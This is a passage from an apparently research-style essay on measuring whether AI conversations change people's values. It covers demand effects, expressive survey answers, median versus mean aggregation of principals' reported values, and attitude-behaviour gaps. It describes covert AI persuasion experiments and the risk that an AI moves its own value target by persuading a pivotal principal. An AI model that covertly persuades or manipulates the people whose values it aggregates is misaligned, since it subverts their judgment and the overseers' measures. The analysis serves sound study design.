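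The gap between the upward and downward groups averaged 0.13 SD with the weak wording and 0.6 SD with the strong wording. Because the researchers pushed the two groups in opposite directions, the average departure from uninstructed behaviour was smaller than the gap. In most tasks, the response to the weak wording was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The largest response to the weak wording was 0.29 SD, in a game where people decide how much money to return to someone who trusted them with it. Responses to the strong wording ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 SD.

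Many of these choices involved real money. In the giving task, people who received no instruction gave a stranger 28% of a dollar. Those who read that giving more would be a favour to the researchers gave 43%, and those who read the same about giving less gave 25%. Where de Quidt and colleagues compared real with hypothetical stakes, participants responded to the instructions about equally under each. Demand effects can therefore influence a donation to an animal charity even though it costs the participant money, at least when it costs less than a dollar. Higher stakes might still weaken these effects. In the key-pressing task, people who earned nothing for their effort responded to the strong wording about three and a half times as much as people who earned a cent per hundred points.

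In a further experiment, about 1,000 people did the same task twice, the second time with a strong instruction added. About 65% of them moved in the direction the instruction favoured, 30% did not move and 5% moved the other way. The bounds would be invalid if too many people defied the instruction, but correcting for this 5% barely changed them.

In the experiments, the weak and strong wordings shifted participants' reports of what the researchers hoped to find by similar amounts, but the strong wording changed behaviour more than four times as much. Perhaps most people do little to support a hypothesis just because they know about it, but do more when asked for a favour. Under the paper's model, both wordings could also lead people to the same guess, with the strong one leaving them more certain of it. The questions about the researchers' hopes offered only two answers, high or low, so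 they didn't measure certainty and can't show which explanation is right.

Paying people for key presses raised their output by 0.69 SD. The weak wording gave bounds of 0.67 to 0.75 SD on this effect, and the strong wording gave bounds of 0.23 to 1.21 SD. Even the strong bounds exclude zero, but they might have included it if the effect had been half as large.

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could create or eliminate a finding by using the strong wording to push the two arms in opposite directions. They tested four well-known comparisons on 236 university students, 756 workers on the online labour marketplace MTurk and 732 members of the research panel Prolific. In one comparison, students decided how much of $20 to give to a local food bank, with or without an equal match. Matching raised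 the amount the food bank received from $8.92 to $17.54. When the researchers pushed donations down in the matched condition and up in the unmatched one, the difference shrank to $6.20 but remained highly significant. No effect expected from earlier research disappeared or reversed in any of the three groups.

The method created an effect where earlier research suggested there was none. That research suggested that people postpone receiving money equally often whether the earlier payment is due today or tomorrow, but opposite instructions produced a significant difference between the two in the larger online samples. Averaged over tasks, the strong wording shifted online participants' responses by only 0.08 to 0.15 SD in either direction, but a large sample can make a shift of that size statistically significant. Demand is therefore a greater threat to a claim that an AI has *some* effect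 on values than to a claim that it has a large one.

These experiments used economic decisions. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers varied explicit cues about their hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 SD (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The effects vary widely, and the effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.46 and 0.89 SD. If effects follow a bell curve with the spread that the meta-analysis estimates, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis, much as Orne suspected, and about a third exceed 0.36 SD. Because of this variation, a researcher can't correct a result for demand effects simply by subtracting 0.21 SD.

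The economists who have studied demand effects most closely are nonetheless not very worried about them. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough, that bounding works well when doubts remain and that the potential impact is limited. All three also co-wrote one of the two sets of experiments just described, so their review is not an independent check on that evidence. They had reached the same conclusion, in the same words, by December 2024, before the AI experiments of 2025 and 2026. In an earlier review, *Experimenter Demand Effects*, Vesterlund suggested that economists find little evidence of demand effects partly because the vast majority of their published studies already follow good practice. Winichakul and colleagues' examples of good practice include neutral descriptions of the choices, anonymous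 decisions with real payoffs and a separate group of people for each condition.

There is much less evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory. *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings* (2012), a systematic review, found only seven studies that set out to measure demand effects on what people do over time, and only one of them was an experiment.

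### Asking the same question twice

Many AI experiments depart from good practice by asking each person the same question before and after a conversation. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), participants rated on an eight-point scale whether defence spending should fall or rise, talked with one of three chatbots, and then rated it again. To limit demand effects, the researchers avoided drawing attention to how the chatbots framed their persuasion.

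Asking the same question twice can still reveal the study's purpose. Orne observed that when people take a test twice with some treatment in between, even "the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". If Dana rates her concern for hens at 4, hears an argument against cages and then sees the same question again, she can infer from the repetition that the researchers are looking for a change, and from the argument which way it should go. A control participant who talked about gardening also sees the question twice but has no clue to the direction, so asking the control arm twice does not remove the problem.

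Repeating a question can also hide a real change, because people who remember giving a 4 may give it again to seem consistent. Which tendency is stronger probably varies from study to study. De Quidt and colleagues found that telling people what the researchers wanted changed their responses about as much when the same people did a task with and without those instructions as when separate groups did. This suggests that people who know what the researchers want don't become much more obliging when they do a task twice, but it doesn't show how much they would infer about the researchers' wishes from the repetition itself.

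Researchers ask the same question before and after the treatment because it makes their estimates much more precise. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variation in the second, and an experiment needs only about a third as many participants. Researchers can keep much of this benefit with less risk of demand effects by putting the first question in a survey some days earlier, among many unrelated ones, or by using a differently worded item that measures the same attitude. They can also ask the first question to only a random half of each arm, which would show whether it changes the treatment effect, but not whether it does so by making people more obliging or more attentive.

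The order of questions can also affect the results. In an influential set of experiments on conspiracy theories, participants named a theory they believed, explained their evidence for it and only then rated their belief in an AI-written summary of what they had said. Because they had just argued for the theory, they might have rated it higher than usual, and their ratings might then have drifted back whatever the AI said. The summary also often included the evidence participants had cited, so a lower rating afterwards might mean only that they had given up those reasons. The experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026) test both possibilities by changing when participants rate their belief and how specific the summary is.

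### When the chatbot says what it wants

De Quidt and colleagues recommend the weak wording for most studies because an explicit statement of the hypothesis is probably more informative than the hints participants pick up. But a chatbot that argues against cages for ten minutes gives participants much more than a hint, so p_L may be close to 1 in the treatment arm and close to 0 among people who discussed gardening. If so, latent demand won't cancel between the arms, and the weak wording may not be strong enough to give valid bounds.

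But Dana may know exactly which way the chatbot is steering her without knowing what result the researchers want. They might hope to show that AI can change people's minds, or that sensible people resist it. She might also dislike being steered by a machine.

Experiments that tell participants a chatbot's goal offer indirect evidence about which reaction is more common. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people reported their attitude to a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for one side. Before the conversation, some saw a card that labelled the chatbot as AI. Others saw a card that also quoted its instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and the instruction to hide its goal. Reading these instructions made the chatbot less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy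 intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes similar experiments, in which a general warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade.

If people changed their answers mainly to please whoever was behind the chatbot, telling them the chatbot's aim should have increased the change. It reduced the change instead, which counts against the simplest version of the demand explanation. But participants could easily have taken a warning about persuasion to mean that the researchers hoped they would resist, so the smaller change might also be a demand effect. Alternatively, the warning may have led people to argue back harder, which would have changed how persuasive the conversation was and not just how they reported its effect. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

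Another defence is that participants would find it hard to guess which result the researchers expect. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied whether a chatbot seemed to belong to the participant's own political side and whether it agreed with the participant. The paper notes that to bias its comparisons, participants would have had to guess not only that the study was about polarisation but also which combination was expected to reduce it. This is a good defence of experiments in which every arm discusses the same subject with a similar chatbot. It is weak when one arm hears an argument about hens and the other chats about gardening, because the obvious guess is also the right one. Even with its more careful design, the paper does not rule out demand effects, and it treats the changes measured straight after the conversation as upper limits on lasting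 change.

In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 participants used a chatbot in ordinary life. For some of them, it covertly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 SD. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation in a survey at the end, which moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. Demand effects could have contributed to the larger figure, because these participants could easily see the conversation's purpose. But they also heard a concentrated case for one side, while the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening and avoid suspicion, so the two figures might differ greatly even without demand effects.

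The earlier experiments allow a rough calculation of how much demand could matter. If bounding and monotonicity hold, latent demand in each arm is no larger than the gap between the upward and downward instructions. If this gap was 0.13 SD in both arms of the survey experiment, the average for the weak wording, demand could account for at most 0.26 of the 0.36 SD. With a gap of 0.20 SD, as the strong wording produced among Winichakul and colleagues' Prolific participants, demand could account for up to 0.40 SD, enough to explain the entire effect. These gaps come from economic tasks and may be quite different for political attitudes. They show only that the general evidence on demand effects cannot settle whether demand explains an effect of this size.

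A direct test would be better, but no published experiment on AI persuasion appears to have randomly varied what participants believed the *researchers* wanted. Adding one would not be difficult. In Dana's study, the researchers could split both the hen and gardening arms into three groups that read an upward instruction, a downward one or none. They should show the instruction after the conversation, just before the question about donations. If Dana read it beforehand, she might argue with the chatbot differently, and the instruction would then change her natural action, not only how she departs from it. Because the chatbot argues so openly, they should probably use the strong wording, or at least include it alongside the weak one.

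Participants also have to believe the instruction. One of Orne's participants remarked that "Psychologists always lie!", and people who assume this will ignore what the researchers tell them, which makes the bounds too narrow. De Quidt and colleagues avoided lying in their weak wording by stating an expectation only about people who saw these particular instructions. Because the instructions included that statement, the researchers really did expect those people to respond in the stated direction.

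If six groups are too expensive, the researchers can have everyone make the decision once without an instruction, then again with one at the end of the study. The repetition can't affect the main result, which comes from the first decision. In an AI study, though, someone who has just declined to donate after ten minutes of argument may not want to be seen giving in to a one-sentence instruction.

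Outside research, it is easier to tell whose wishes people might be trying to meet, but the problem is more troubling. An AI that talks with its principals about animal welfare and then asks how much they care about it is both persuading them and collecting their answers. They don't have to guess what a researcher wants, because they have just heard the AI's case. If they are inclined to be agreeable, they know which answer would agree with it.

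## Expressive and strategic answers

Dana might also shade her answers for reasons other than pleasing a researcher. If a ban on cages has become one party's cause, she can use a survey to show which side she is on. She can also use her ratings to move an AI's target closer to what she wants, if the AI bases its target on them.

Expressive responding means giving a survey answer that is more partisan than one's underlying perceptions. Nearly all the evidence on it comes from American Democrats and Republicans answering questions about facts, because researchers can check those answers against the truth. Researchers can't check answers about values this way, which limits how far the evidence applies to them.

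### Misreporting and congenial inference

Suppose a survey asks Frank, a Republican, whether unemployment fell while Barack Obama was president. Frank knows that it did, but he says it rose because he doesn't want to give a Democrat credit. Researchers call this kind of deliberate misreporting "cheerleading".

But Frank may have no figure in mind. People often build an answer on the spot from whatever they can recall, and Frank's dislike of Obama may lead him to think of a neighbour's lost job before a nephew's new one. If he concludes that unemployment rose, he has made a congenial inference. He believes his answer, though he might have reached a different one if he had thought more even-handedly. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, add that he could give the same answer without any wish to favour a party. If he knows only that he generally trusts Republicans with the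 economy, "it rose" may be his honest best guess.

These accounts have different implications for behaviour. If Frank is misreporting, he can still use the true figure when he votes or decides whether to look for a new job. If he is making a congenial inference, he will probably make it again when he votes, so his biased answer is a fair guide to his vote. Similarly, if Dana calls cages cruel only to support her side, her answer is weak evidence of which eggs she buys when nobody is watching. But if her politics makes her think of the worst farms whenever hens come up, she may think of them in the supermarket too.

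### Two photographs

The clearest evidence of misreporting comes from the days after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when the White House press secretary claimed that it had drawn the largest audience ever. Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults that weekend and the following Monday (*This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, 2017). Half the respondents saw one photograph of Trump's crowd and one of Obama's, and had to say which was which. Among Trump voters, 41% got it wrong, compared with 8% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 21% of non-voters. Some of these mistakes were probably honest guesses by people who had never seen the pictures.

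The other half saw the same photographs and answered a simpler question: "Which photo has more people?" Among Trump voters, 15% chose the photo with the visibly smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters. By party, about 15% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats chose it. Congenial inference can hardly explain this result, because people don't need to search their memory to compare two photographs.

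Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found a weaker version of the same pattern. The original 15% may be an underestimate, because respondents who didn't recognise the pictures had no reason to give a false answer. Even so, Bullock and Lenz think people rarely say one thing while confident of another, mainly because they are seldom confident about political facts.

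### Paying for correct answers

Few questions are as easy as the one about the photographs, so researchers more often pay people for correct answers and see whether the parties' answers converge. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, use a simple model to explain when this should work. A question has two possible answers, and one flatters the respondent's party. Let p be the probability, in the respondent's own view, that the flattering answer is true. Let c be the pleasure of giving that answer and I the payment for being correct, on a scale where giving an answer one is certain of is worth 1. The flattering answer is then worth (1 + I)p + c, and the other is worth (1 + I)(1 − p). The respondent gives the flattering answer if

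c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

Suppose Frank's c is 0.6 and he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that unemployment rose. Without payment, the right-hand side is 0.4, so he says that it rose. A payment worth 1 raises the right-hand side to 0.8, and he now says that it fell. But if Frank has no idea whether it rose or fell, p is 0.5 and the right-hand side is zero however large the payment, so he loses nothing by giving the answer that favours his party.

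For this reason, Bullock and colleagues also offered some people a smaller payment for admitting that they didn't know. In their two experiments, paying only for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 55% and 60%. Adding the payment for "don't know" brought the reduction to about 80%. People chose "don't know" 46% of the time when it paid and 15% of the time when it earned nothing. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the parties' apparent differences in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

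The payments don't show how much of this was misreporting. Bullock, reviewing the evidence with Lenz six years later, accepted that money may also make people think harder, which would make them less likely to infer whatever answer suits them. Malka and Adelman point out in *Expressive Survey Responding* that the researchers who found the largest reduction counted each "don't know" as a neutral answer. The gap therefore shrank whenever an unsure person took the money for saying "don't know" instead of offering a sincere best guess. Payment can also create a demand effect if people give the answer they think the researcher believes is true.

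### How much of the gap is display?

A 2026 reanalysis of the raw data from 44 American studies gives the broadest estimate, covering 242 questions and about 71,000 respondents. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 19% of the scale in the control groups and about 14% in the groups that researchers paid, asked to be honest or otherwise discouraged from expressive responding. Expressive responding therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the measured gap, or more if some treatments were too weak to remove all of it.

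Both accounts imply that expressive responding should be most common among strong partisans and among educated people, who know better which answers make each side look good. Neither pattern appeared in the pooled data, so the cause of expressive responding is less certain than its existence.

The average also hides large differences between questions. Malka and Adelman point out that the early payment experiments mostly asked questions on which the parties barely disagreed. In later experiments on bitterly disputed claims, such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016, most gaps between the parties were 30 to 50 points, and payment reduced them by only about a third. Payment did not narrow the gaps on questions about COVID-19.

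Professed belief in political rumours has been especially resistant to efforts to get sincere answers. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, tested whether Republicans who said that Obama was a Muslim meant it. In a control group, 44% said he was, compared with 42% of Republicans who could finish the survey five minutes early by denying it. Fahey (2023), in *The Big Lie*, found that encouraging accuracy did not reduce false claims about the 2020 election and sometimes backfired.

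Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, tried several techniques to reduce insincere answers about the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election. Neither asking people to be honest nor letting them first say whether electing Joe Biden was the wrong decision made a detectable difference. They then used bets on the future, which don't require the respondent and the researcher to agree on what is true now. In November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would be president the day after the coming inauguration. When the same people chose a ticket for a $100 draw that would pay out only if they were right, 20.9% picked Trump, so about a fifth of the original predictions seem to have been insincere. In July 2021, they ran a randomised version about rumours that Trump would return to office by the end of August, and 14.9% predicted his return without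 money at stake, compared with 14.5% with it. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports another betting experiment, which found no evidence of expressive responding.

These results are compatible with those of Bullock and colleagues. People display loyalty on only some questions, so researchers need to test the particular question they rely on. A sincere answer may also be tentative. About half the Republicans who blamed fraud for Biden's victory said it was "definitely" the cause, and the rest said "probably".

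Malka and Adelman also think that insincere answers may predict conduct well. They argue that the loyalty that makes Frank deny good economic news also shapes his vote, and that if he has to concede one awkward fact, he will find another reason to support his party. In Bullock and colleagues' data, factual answers predicted people's votes better when no money was at stake. This is a good reason to think that the answers reveal loyalty, but they may still misreport belief, because someone who doesn't believe a claim can act just like someone who does.

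### Which remedies work for values

Malka and Adelman found no convincing evidence that people misreport their attitudes on divisive issues. Bullock and colleagues had suggested that they might, but had tested only factual beliefs. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the best techniques for exposing insincerity work only when there is a fact to compare the answer with.

| Technique | Effect on partisan answers about facts | Use for values |
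|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | The gap falls by about 6 points, a third of its size | None, because no answer is correct |
| Bets on future events | From no detectable change to a fifth fewer partisan predictions | Only for beliefs about what will happen |
| Honesty requests | The gap falls by about 2 points | Possible but weak |
| Asking the unasked question | The gap falls by about 2 points, with large differences between studies | Possible if researchers guess what people want to express |
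| List experiments | No detectable change | Possible but very imprecise |
| Checks against records | Clear misreporting in one case | Only for reports of conduct |

Nobody can pay Dana for correctly answering "How important is animal welfare to you?" Researchers could instead pay her for correctly predicting how much she will give to an animal charity next month. But she controls the donation, so she could give more just to earn the payment, which would then change the behaviour it was meant to reveal.

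Official records have a similar limit, since they can be used to check what people say they did but not how much someone like Dana cares about hens. After Republican politicians attacked voting by mail in 2020, researchers compared Florida voters' answers with official data and found that a sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by mail claimed that they usually voted in person.

Researchers can add a request for honesty to any question. Graham and Yair asked people to say what they believed to be true regardless of their feelings about the people and events involved. That wording would have to change for questions about values, because Dana's feelings about animals are part of what the researchers want to know. They could ask her to set aside what her party stands for, but that might remind her of it.

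Asking people directly about what they want to express gives them another outlet for it. A diner who hated the food may rate the service "terrible" if service is the only question on the card, but rate it fairly after rating the food. In Dana's study, researchers could first ask what people think of animal rights activists and the farm lobby. But this might change what people consider when forming their next answer, as well as how honestly they give it.

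List experiments estimate how many people agree with a statement without asking anyone to reveal whether they do. Each person in a control group sees, say, four statements and reports only *how many* they agree with. Another group sees the same four plus "Animals matter as much as people". If the control group averages 1.2 and the other group 1.5, about 30% of people agree with the extra statement.

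Hiding individual answers, as list experiments do, may do little to reduce expressive responding. Berinsky's list experiment estimated that 37% of Republicans believed Obama was a Muslim, seven points lower than the direct question did. Bullock and Lenz interpreted the difference as cheerleading, but the 2026 reanalysis found no reliable evidence of expressive responding in any list experiment. Graham and Huber (2022) found in *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions* that expressive responding seems to come more from internal satisfaction than from a wish to be heard. This may explain the reanalysis result, since people who enjoy siding with their party can still do so anonymously.

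The method is also imprecise. Graham and Yair's estimate for Republicans came from about 1,600 people and had a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. If an AI experiment used lists of the same quality in two arms of that size, a difference between the arms would have to exceed about 12 points to be statistically significant.

Choosing a different question may help more than any of these corrections. Using daily Gallup data, Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) found that questions about society were the most likely to draw politicised answers, while people's reports on their own finances were less sensitive to partisanship. Similarly, asking Dana what guides her own choices may draw fewer expressive answers than asking what the country should care about. Schwartz's portraits already ask people about themselves.

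### How less display can look like changed values

Expressive responding, like other biases in self-reports, cancels out if it is equal in both arms of an experiment, but a conversation with an AI could change how much people want to display their loyalty.

Suppose researchers ask people to rate the importance of farm animals' welfare from 0 to 100, in a country where Party A has taken up the cause and Party B mocks it. Members of Party A overstate their concern by 2.5 points on average, and members of Party B understate theirs by the same amount. A calm conversation about how farms work makes members of both parties forget the political contest for a while and answer sincerely. The numbers are invented, except for the two reported gaps, which match the averages in the 2026 reanalysis.

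| | Party A, true | Party A, reported | Party B, true | Party B, reported | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 57 | 59.5 | 43 | 40.5 | 19 |
| After the conversation | 57 | 57 | 43 | 43 | 14 |

The researchers would see the parties' values move five points closer together, although nobody's values had changed.

If only one side overstates its views to show loyalty, the overall average can move as well. Suppose the parties are equally large, Party A overstates by five points and Party B answers accurately. The average report is 52.5 without the conversation and 50 after it, which makes it look as if the AI made people care less about animals. If answers have an SD of 25 points, this false effect is 0.1 SD, about three times the shift in attitudes after eight weeks of covert persuasion in the field experiment on universal basic income.

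The error can also go in the opposite direction. A chatbot that mentions which party supports a ban might remind people that they can use their answers to cheer for their party, and the answers of the two parties' supporters would then move apart. Bullock and colleagues raise this possibility about experiments in which party labels widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The labels may have changed people's attitudes, or only how satisfying it was to give a loyal answer.

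To test for a false effect, researchers can give a random half of each arm a chance to express their loyalty before the main question. Suppose this removes half of the reported gap between the parties that comes from displaying loyalty. Without the conversation, the gap falls from 19 points to 16.5, but after the conversation it stays at 14 because none of it comes from display. The apparent effect of the conversation drops from 5 points to 2.5. If the parties' values had really moved 5 points closer and display were the same in both arms, the effect would stay at 5.

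Such a test would need about 50,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting that drop of 2.5 points, assuming an SD of 25 points within each party and no earlier answers to adjust for. Smaller studies can rule out only much larger amounts of display.

### When answers set the target

An expressive answer can be satisfying in itself, whereas a respondent gives a strategic answer to influence whoever acts on the results. The two motives can overlap. *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle* (Garrett, Bond and Nisbet, 2025) describes a debate over whether people profess falsehoods partly to sway others.

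In a poll of a thousand people, one answer moves the average by at most a thousandth of the scale. Each of an AI's five principals would have far more influence. Suppose their true concern for animals, from 0 to 10, is 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and Dana's is 7. Each wants the AI's target to be as close as possible to their own number. If the AI aims at the mean and everyone is honest, the target is 5. Dana can raise it to 5.6 by reporting 10. But the others can misreport too. If everyone knows the rule and what the others will report, they settle on reports of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The target is then 4, and the principal whose true concern is 4 has reported 0.

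These reports would also measure change poorly, because a real change of two points can look like no change or like a change of five. If a conversation raises Dana's concern from 7 to 9, her best report is still 10. If it raises the second principal's concern from 3 to 5, that principal's best report rises from 0 to 5.

Voting theorists call a rule strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a better result by misreporting what they want. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner without using chance. If at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins.

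The median is strategy-proof when the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With honest reports of 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, the median is 4. Dana can't raise it by reporting 10, because her honest report is already above it. She can only lower it, by reporting less than 4, which would take it further from what she wants.

Applying these results to AI targets is an inference, because the theorems concern people who understand the rule and know what they want from it, while an AI's principals may have little idea how it combines their answers. The median also works better for single ratings than for competing priorities. Suppose three principals divide 100 points among animal welfare, low prices and tradition, and their divisions are (60, 40, 0), (0, 60, 40) and (40, 0, 60). The median for each value is 40, and the three medians add up to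 120. If the AI scales them down to total 100, a principal's report on one value affects the weight of the others, and principals can again gain by misreporting.

Even on a single scale, taking the median removes only the incentive to exaggerate in order to gain influence. Dana loses nothing by reporting 10 instead of 7, so she may still report 10 if she enjoys showing her support for animals.

Principals may also misreport whether they changed. Suppose designers discard any change that an AI's conversations caused, to keep the AI from shaping its own target. If Dana's concern rises from 5 to 7 and she endorses the change, she has a reason to deny that the conversation caused it. A principal who dislikes how the others are changing has a reason to accuse the AI of manipulating them. If the designers instead freeze the target at the first survey, principals have a reason to exaggerate in that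 survey, and anyone who starts at 10 can't report a later rise.

In a study, researchers can weaken these motives by keeping the answers from the AI and telling participants so. They could also tell a random half of participants that their answers will affect the AI's target, if that is true, and measure how much the two groups' answers differ. The answers can't be kept from an AI that asks its principals what they value in order to serve them, because it needs the answers to do so.

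Using the median of principals' reported values as the target gives them no reason to lie, but it may also make it easier for an AI to move that target by changing one person's mind. If the true values are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and the AI persuades the middle principal to go from 4 to 7, the mean rises by only 0.6 but the median rises by 3.

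## How far stated attitudes predict voting, giving and buying

Even people who answer sincerely may not act on their answers. Dana can mean it when she calls cages cruel and still buy caged eggs because they cost less. Psychologists call this difference between what people say they favour and what they do the attitude–behaviour gap, and have studied it for more than ninety years.

### Matching the question to the act

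In the early 1930s, when hostility to Chinese people was common in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the country with a young Chinese couple. They stopped at 251 hotels, campsites, restaurants and cafés, and only one turned them away. Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask whether the place would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90% said no.

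LaPiere's *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934) became the standard example of the gap between stated attitudes and behaviour. It compared how hotels and restaurants treated a visiting Chinese couple with their later replies to a letter asking whether they would accept Chinese guests. The comparison is loose because the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who received the couple. The letter was also about Chinese people in general, while the staff met two pleasant guests and would have had to refuse them in person.

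Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen studies in 1969 and found that the correlation between attitudes and behaviour was rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. He doubted that people have stable attitudes that guide what they do. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied in 1977 that many of these studies had compared a general attitude with a specific act, one with a particular target, context and time. They argued that an attitude predicts an act well only if the researcher measures both at the same level of generality.

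Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) asked women about their attitudes to contraception and, two years later, whether they had used the pill. More specific attitudes predicted use better. The correlation with use was 0.08 for attitudes to birth control in general, 0.32 for attitudes to the pill, 0.53 for attitudes to using it, and 0.57 for attitudes to using it in the next two years.

General attitudes do better at predicting general patterns of conduct. Suppose an attitude correlates at r with each of k acts, and the acts correlate at c with one another. Its correlation with the total number of acts is

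kr / √(k + k(k − 1)c)

If an attitude correlates at 0.2 with each of ten acts, and the acts correlate at 0.1 with one another, the attitude correlates at 0.46 with their total. Russell Weigel and Lee Newman found a similar pattern in 1976, when they gave residents of an American town chances to sign petitions, pick up litter and recycle. Residents' environmental concern correlated at about 0.3 with a typical single act and at 0.62 with an index of all the acts.

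Dana's answer to "Will you buy free-range eggs this Friday?" will predict Friday's purchase better than a values inventory does, partly because she considers the price and what is already in her fridge when she answers. For the same reason, her answer is weaker evidence of what she values. To test whether a value has changed, researchers need to observe many different acts.

### Predicting conduct and changing it

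Two questions are easy to confuse: whether people with different attitudes behave differently, and whether changing someone's attitude changes that person's behaviour.

*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.30 between attitudes and later behaviour across 426 studies. If both follow bell curves, a person in the top half for attitude has about a 60% chance of being in the top half for behaviour. Intentions, meaning decisions to act, predict behaviour somewhat better, with an average correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies. Much of this is because people tend to approve of what they already do and keep doing it. Once researchers adjust for past behaviour, the averages fall to 0.14 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions.

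The strength of the link varies widely around these averages. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and at 0.27 among people with unstable ones. Intentions also predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same goal takes more of their time and money. When people don't do what they say, it may therefore be as much because they lack the means as because they lack conviction.

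Finding out whether changing people's attitudes changes their behaviour takes experiments. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, point out that how well something predicts behaviour doesn't show how much changing it would affect behaviour. For example, people raised by vegetarians may disapprove of meat and also never have learned to cook it. Disapproval would then correlate with buying less meat even if it had no effect on purchases, in which case persuading someone raised eating meat to disapprove of it wouldn't change what they buy. Conversely, attitudes may affect purchases but correlate only weakly with them, because differences in income and taste matter more.

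Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions. Conner and Norman report that intentions rose by an average of 0.66 SD and behaviour by 0.36 SD. They also report that the effect on behaviour was smaller when the follow-up lasted more than about eleven weeks, when people had little control over the behaviour and when circumstances favoured habit. A later review of 87 treatments that changed attitudes found an average rise of 0.47 SD in attitudes and 0.38 SD in behaviour. For physical activity alone, another review found that a rise of 0.45 SD in intentions came with a rise of only 0.15 SD in behaviour.

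The change of mind explains only part of the change in behaviour. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments in which intentions barely moved (0.07 SD) but behaviour rose by 0.20 SD. Treatments can work in other ways, for instance by making people more confident that they can do something. If the two groups of experiments were otherwise alike, an extra 0.59 SD of intention would have added only 0.16 SD of behaviour, or about 0.27 SD of behaviour for each SD of intention. The reviews left out treatments that failed to change minds significantly, which probably inflates the average changes in attitudes and intentions.

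Suppose a conversation improves people's attitudes by 0.4 SD. If behaviour changes between 0.27 and 0.81 times as much as attitudes (the review of attitudes implies the upper figure), their behaviour should move by about 0.1 to 0.3 SD. An experiment needs about 175 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 SD, but nearly 1,600 for 0.1 SD. A study of ordinary size that finds a change in attitudes but none in behaviour may therefore have been too small to detect the change in behaviour.

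### Voting: a public record of turnout and a secret choice

Researchers can check claims about turnout because American states keep public records of who voted. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (2023) describes a commercial file, built from such records, that lists each voter's name, birth date and address, whether they voted, and by what method.

In *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records*, Enamorado and Imai (2020) matched respondents from two large surveys to a national file of more than 180 million people. In the surveys, 76.0% and 83.8% of respondents said they had voted in the 2016 presidential election, but actual turnout was about 58.8%. Among respondents whom the file listed as not having voted, 30 to 40% said they had.

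Surveys also overstate turnout outside the United States. *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) reports that 91.6% of respondents in a survey around Estonia's 2023 election said they had voted or intended to, while adjusted turnout was 70.7%. *A small-area ecological approach for estimating vote changes and their determinants* (2025) cites a study of 184 elections in 55 countries in which surveys overestimated turnout by almost 15%.

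Surveys overstate turnout partly because some respondents falsely say they voted. People who vote are also more willing to answer surveys, and an interview about politics may prompt someone to vote. Enamorado and Imai cite an analysis of a 2012 survey that attributed six percentage points of the excess to false claims, four to who took part and three to the survey's own effect on turnout. Other researchers blame poor records and failed matches, which can make a true report of voting look false. The national voter file listed only 131 million voters in an election in which about 136.7 million people voted. But Enamorado and Imai's matched data closely reproduced actual turnout, so matching errors probably do not explain most of the gap.

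People who are educated, partisan and interested in politics are especially likely to claim a vote they didn't cast. If talking to an AI makes participants in an experiment more interested in politics, it might make them more likely to claim falsely that they voted, as well as more likely to vote. Overreporting would then be higher in the treatment group than in the control group, so comparing the two would not cancel out the bias.

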